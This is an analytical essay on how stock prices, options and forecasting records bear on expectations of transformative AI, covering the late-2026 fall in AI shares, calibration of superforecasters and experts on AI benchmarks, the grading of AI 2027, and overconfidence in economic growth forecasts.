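According to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026), Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, which made the company worth about $5.7 trillion. By 1 December they had lost about 34%, or almost $2 trillion.

The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.5% in one week in mid-October. The Business Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wakeup call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) links the drop to signs of slower revenue growth at Anthropic and to the falling price of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Treasury yields fell in the same week.

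A bigger fall came on 5 November, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reports that a large fund of semiconductor shares lost 12%, and also mentions rising interest rates and company debt. Nvidia had published no bad news that day, and its rival AMD had just reported that data-centre sales had more than doubled. Later in November, investors also worried about a leadership crisis at Nvidia and "circular financing", in which AI companies fund the customers who buy from them.

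Almost none of this news was about what AI will eventually be able to do. The October prices seem to have depended on companies continuing to build quickly, borrow cheaply and increase their sales over the next few years. Investors also changed their minds about AI companies much more than about the economy. Between 6 October and 4 November, Nvidia fell by 16.3% and the S&P 500 by 1.6%.

The falls can't show how much weight investors had given to a transformation. If half of Nvidia's October value came from a 10% chance of an enormous boom, cutting that chance to about 3% would explain the whole 34% drop. For a company like the one in the Anthropic example, raising the required return by 1.8 percentage points would cause the same drop with no change in expected profits.

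Anthropic's shares illustrate the risk of reading too much into any one price. They briefly fell below $83 in the last week of November, then closed at $110.76 on 1 December. If the price measured the odds of transformative AI, those odds would have risen by a third in about a week.

### Putting a price on the tail

Options come closest to pricing an extreme outcome directly. A call option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price on a set date, so on that date it has value only if the share is trading above the fixed price. For example, a share might cost $158, and two-year options to buy it at $400 and $410 might cost $4.00 and $3.70. A trader who buys the first option and sells the second pays 30 cents, and collects $10 if the share ends above $410. With two years' interest at 5%, she pays about 3.3 cents for each dollar she would collect, which implies a chance of about 3.3% that the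 share ends above $410.

As with betting contracts, the real chance depends on how much investors would value the winnings. It is about 6.6% if a boom would halve the value of a dollar to them, and about 1% if AI would make them poorer and so roughly triple that value, as in Chen's model.

Options also expire too soon to be much use for gauging expectations of transformative AI. Those on individual American shares usually run for no more than about three years, and those on the S&P 500 for about five. An option on Nvidia bought in December 2026 would therefore expire by around the end of 2029, before the Metaculus median date for general AI and two decades before the LEAP experts' conditional median. The VIX, the best-known measure based on option prices, covers only the next 30 days. During trading on 5 November it rose by 40% to 23.28, equivalent to a typical move in the S&P 500 of about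 7% over the next month.

Banks often publish optimistic and pessimistic valuations of a share, but these usually look about a year ahead, and many don't include probabilities. Companies sometimes describe far larger possibilities when they sell shares. Wachter and Wachter report that SpaceX's listing document put the yearly market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, equal to 84% of US output. Most of that figure is an estimate of the entire digital economy, and Wachter and Wachter treat it as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

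A survey could distinguish investors who own AI shares as insurance from those betting on a shared boom more directly than any of these prices can. It would ask investors how likely they think it is that AI companies' profits will rise tenfold within ten years, and how they would expect their own incomes to change if that happened. Those who own the shares as insurance would expect to be poorer, while those betting on a boom would expect to be richer.

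## Whether past forecasts allowed for enough surprise

Surveys and prices show what people expect, but not whether they have allowed for enough uncertainty. Many short-range AI forecasts have come due since 2022, and the record of economic growth forecasts goes back decades.

### How many misses are too many

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well judged, about four of 20 outcomes should fall outside them, about two above and two below. More will sometimes fall outside by chance, so the table compares this forecaster with one whose "80%" intervals contain only 60% of outcomes. It assumes the 20 questions are independent.

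| Misses out of 20 | Chance if the intervals are right | Chance if they contain only 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 20% | 87% |
| 8 or more | 3% | 58% |
| 10 or more | 0.3% | 24% |

Ten or more misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but a lower count would prove little, because even the overconfident forecaster would have fewer than ten about three-quarters of the time.

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent, because a better way of training models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading in the same year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a year of startling progress, in which 65% of outcomes fall outside the intervals, and that in any other year 15% do. The intervals are still right on average (0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%). But the chance of ten or more misses among 20 questions is about 9.5%, more than 30 times as high as it would be if the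 questions were independent. In this example, 20 linked questions provide about as much information as five independent ones.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

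For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chance that each group gave to what happened. The paper doesn't count how many outcomes fell inside people's intervals. "Domain experts" here means people answering questions in their own field.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
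| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of a result at least this good, all four results beat both groups' medians. Three of the four also exceeded the superforecasters' 90th percentile, which only one outcome in ten should exceed. Only the Olympiad result exceeded the domain experts' 90th percentile.

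The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so multiplying the probabilities in each column greatly exaggerates the surprise. It gives a chance of 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. At the other extreme, if the hardest result guaranteed the rest, the chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters did badly on either calculation. The experts also expected too little progress, but an 8.6% event could just be bad luck.

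The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

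Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and across all the questions the two groups scored almost the same. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared specialists' common optimism about their own field, which happened to be more accurate for AI.

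Individual participants in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot. These medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

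At least one forecaster was much less surprised by AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* describes his July 2022 predictions of the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well inside an 80% interval. Two results can't establish that he was well calibrated, and he was forecasting only one year ahead. But they suggest that a forecaster using the information available that summer didn't have to expect slow progress.

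#### What the same people expected of AGI

The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median probabilities:

| AGI, according to Bostrom, by | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

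Only five domain experts answered, so another five could have given quite different figures in the last column. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. Samotsvety used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, but those differences probably don't fully explain a 31-fold gap between two groups of practised forecasters.

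In a separate question, superforecasters and experts forecast when an "advanced AI" would pass much the same tests as in the harder Metaculus question, except the one involving a model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. The current Metaculus median for general AI is late 2030. If that is right, the date will fall before the superforecasters' interval, despite its 85-year width, and just inside the experts' interval.

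The benchmark results are only limited evidence that the superforecasters' AGI dates were also too late. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so the scores are not a guide to whose view of the distant future to trust. However, that comparison covered all subjects, not only AI, and a person who underestimated how capable AI would be in 2025 has at least one specific reason to move their AI forecasts earlier.

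### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

By late 2025, forecasters had seen three years of rapid AI progress and could have corrected for it, but the LEAP experts still seem to have expected too little progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

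The experts were therefore off by about five years, but the test is small. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in six. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been somewhat lucky, although its score is still the one used to judge the forecast.

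By May, Mythos had already achieved more than four-fifths of the gain on METR's software tasks that the panel's experts expected between April and the end of 2026. Their median forecast was still slightly higher, so it hasn't yet proved too low.

Forecasting itself may be another case. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for when AI would beat a baseline set by superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The 2028 date could still prove right, because the question was when AI would beat the baseline rather than match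 it. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress of the three groups on this question, so they don't expect slower AI progress than others on every subject.

#### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who already believed in fast AI progress did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

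| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
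| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores during the survey, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The high forecast was 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a score that faulty tests may have made impossible. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the problems models most often fail on that benchmark have tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI had doubted that errors in the benchmark explained the shortfall.

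For Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and simply reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Extending a trend line would have prevented only the first mistake.

These results don't show that believers in early AGI make better forecasts. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though chance could explain the difference. A person can also predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how closely benchmarks relate to AGI.

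### When progress fell short of bold forecasts

Some people expected too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. One person offered to bet up to $100,000 that a system called HOC could prove theorems as well as he could by the end of the year, and it couldn't. Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten, so one failure is only weak evidence that he was overconfident.

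*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many more predictions that can be checked. It describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

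The individual results vary a great deal:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but reached only 74.5%.
- The length of coding tasks that AI could do grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation matching the scenario. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project had originally published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
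- Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025 instead of June.
- AI sped up AI research much less than the scenario had it doing.

The 65% depends on how the project averages these results. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power. The project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate. This is sensible, though either of the other figures would have made the scenario look noticeably better.

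The low score for AI research mostly reflects a revised starting estimate, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by someone who worked on the grading. The project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025, so its end-of-year figure was close to its original figure for the start of the year. The commenter also says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

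In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter sales are well above that revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, but its stock market value of $2 trillion is a fifth below the scenario's.

An interval test can't be applied to a scenario, which gives no range of dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that he and his co-authors gave up some plausibility for detail. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The 65% is therefore a fair test of Kokotajlo's central forecast at that time, but not of whether his range of dates was too narrow. If the pace stayed at 65%, the scenario's events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moves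 that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A delay of one to three years is small compared with the gap between this forecast and LEAP's.

### Impressive machines and slow effects

Some of the evidence fits a popular summary of this history, that AI's abilities advance as fast as optimists predict but its usefulness grows as slowly as sceptics predict. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The personal assistants that companies launched that year didn't catch on widely, although *AI 2027* had predicted they wouldn't. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to jump, partly because AI would disrupt the job market, but that concern hardly changed.

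The trial covers one setting, and its tools are now old. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding output. That is also weak evidence, because METR's programmers had worked more slowly with AI, and staff may overrate a product their company sells. Even if the estimate is accurate, AI research as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of two, because coding is only one part of it.

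Revenue fits the popular summary poorly, because even enthusiasts expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that would have produced $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

But AI companies' revenue can be twice what everyone forecast without visibly changing the economy. The $30.4 billion was about 0.1% of US output, and spending on AI doesn't measure the output gained from it. A company may buy AI tools to try them out or to avoid falling behind, and its productivity may rise later or not at all. AI companies' sales have beaten the forecasts, but the evidence about productivity is mixed and mostly comes from software.

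Mainstream forecasts of AI's effect on growth have hardly been tested. The economists' forecast for 2025 to 2029 can't be scored until 2030, and scoring it will show only whether growth was unusual over those five years. Forecasts of explosive growth mostly concern the 2030s or later, so the absence of a boom so far doesn't count against them.

### How economic forecasters have done

Economists' forecasts on other subjects provide a longer record. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of the range forecasts that the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time.

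Psychologists call this overprecision, meaning that people put too much probability close to their favoured answer. It is common well beyond economics. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% intervals can contain the truth as little as half the time. Overprecision differs from optimism, and Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism in the survey, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

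The New York Fed's economics blog reached a more qualified result with the same survey. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares the size of forecasters' errors with the uncertainty they stated between 1982 and 2022. It uses the ratio

squared forecast error / variance of the stated forecast

which should average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below one, so forecasters were slightly *under*confident. The results are imprecise, especially for inflation, and they depend on how one turns answers about ranges into a curve. They are clearest for growth forecasts more than a year and a half ahead.

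If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of two means that an 80% interval really contains about 64% of outcomes, and a ratio of four means that it contains about 48%. To correct this, a forecaster would have to widen the interval by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The economists' interval for growth from 2025 to 2029, 1.0% to 4.0%, would become 0.4% to 4.6% with the smaller correction and −0.5% to 5.5% with the larger. The comparison is loose, because a five-year average differs from growth in a single year. Even so, correcting for ordinary overconfidence widens the interval enough to include a bad slump or a strong boom, but leaves explosive growth far outside it.

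#### Growth over 50 to 100 years

Economists who forecast climate damage need growth estimates for the whole century, and several have found the usual ranges too narrow. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a survey of experts with a statistical model. They estimated median growth in world output per person of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is a bell curve, the 80% interval runs from 0.7% to 3.5%. Over 90 years, output per person would less than double at the lower rate and grow to 22 times its starting level at the higher one.

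This was much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. The University of Illinois's *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018) reports a greater than 35% chance that carbon concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario, which means the standard scenarios covered far too narrow a range.

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) forecasts growth using only past growth, from 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. It gives a 67% chance that growth per person in the United States will average between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over the next 50 years. Its 90% intervals for individual countries are typically five percentage points wide.

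They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977 and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Relative to the global trend, about half the countries ended up in the bottom quarter of the model's forecast range, where only a quarter should have been. The forecasts were too optimistic, so the model gave long slumps too little weight even though it was built to allow for them. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

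These studies don't imply that the economists' intervals for the late 2040s are too narrow. The intervals run from 0.4% to 5.0%, which is wide by historical standards, although a five-year average should vary more than a 50-year one. Any argument that they leave out too much on the fast side has to rest on AI rather than on the history of growth.

The wide climate intervals also give explosive growth little probability. Suppose the world economy grew by 30% a year per person for one decade and by 2.1% a year in the other 80 years. Average growth over the 90 years would be 4.9%. A bell curve based on Christensen and colleagues' figures puts the chance of an average that high at about 0.6%. Their estimate is based on past growth and the judgement of experts surveyed before 2018, and it was not designed to measure how likely transformative AI is.

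### Wrong centres, narrow intervals and lost tails

The clearest error in the AI forecasts is in their medians. Superforecasters and AI experts both set theirs too low for AI's test scores in 2022, and LEAP's experts did so again for programming in late 2025. The 2022 results may reflect a single surprise about language models that showed up in four tests, but the repetition three years later suggests a habit of underestimating progress. People who follow AI enthusiastically don't share this habit. Their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right on average, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

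It is harder to show that the AI intervals were too narrow, because a low median can push outcomes outside an interval of any reasonable width. If the superforecasters had adopted the domain experts' forecasts in 2022, only one of the four AI results would have landed above their 90th percentile. Most of their misses could therefore have come from medians that were too low. General economic forecasters, by contrast, have set intervals that were too narrow for growth more than a year ahead. Their forecasts have not leaned strongly towards optimism, so they should allow for more surprises in both directions.

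Summaries have also hidden useful disagreement. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 33% on the hard programming problems by 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, and GPT-5.2 probably surprised that group much less. In climate economics, researchers have cut off tails on purpose. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* recounts criticism that the US government's five growth scenarios didn't span the true uncertainty. Researchers replaced them with the much wider distribution from Müller, Stock and Watson, but trimmed its far ends because some of the incomes there looked implausible, according to *The Social Cost of Carbon*. Trimming is reasonable for estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but it removes the outcomes that matter most for transformative AI.

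Small samples make those tails difficult to recover from the 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15%, half the usual threshold for explosive growth, in some year before 2100. The superforecasters put it at 2.75%, while five AI domain experts, from the group that had forecast the benchmarks better, put it at 25%. The institute and Hadshar found a median of 5% among 23 domain experts in a follow-up survey, which offered no rewards for accuracy.
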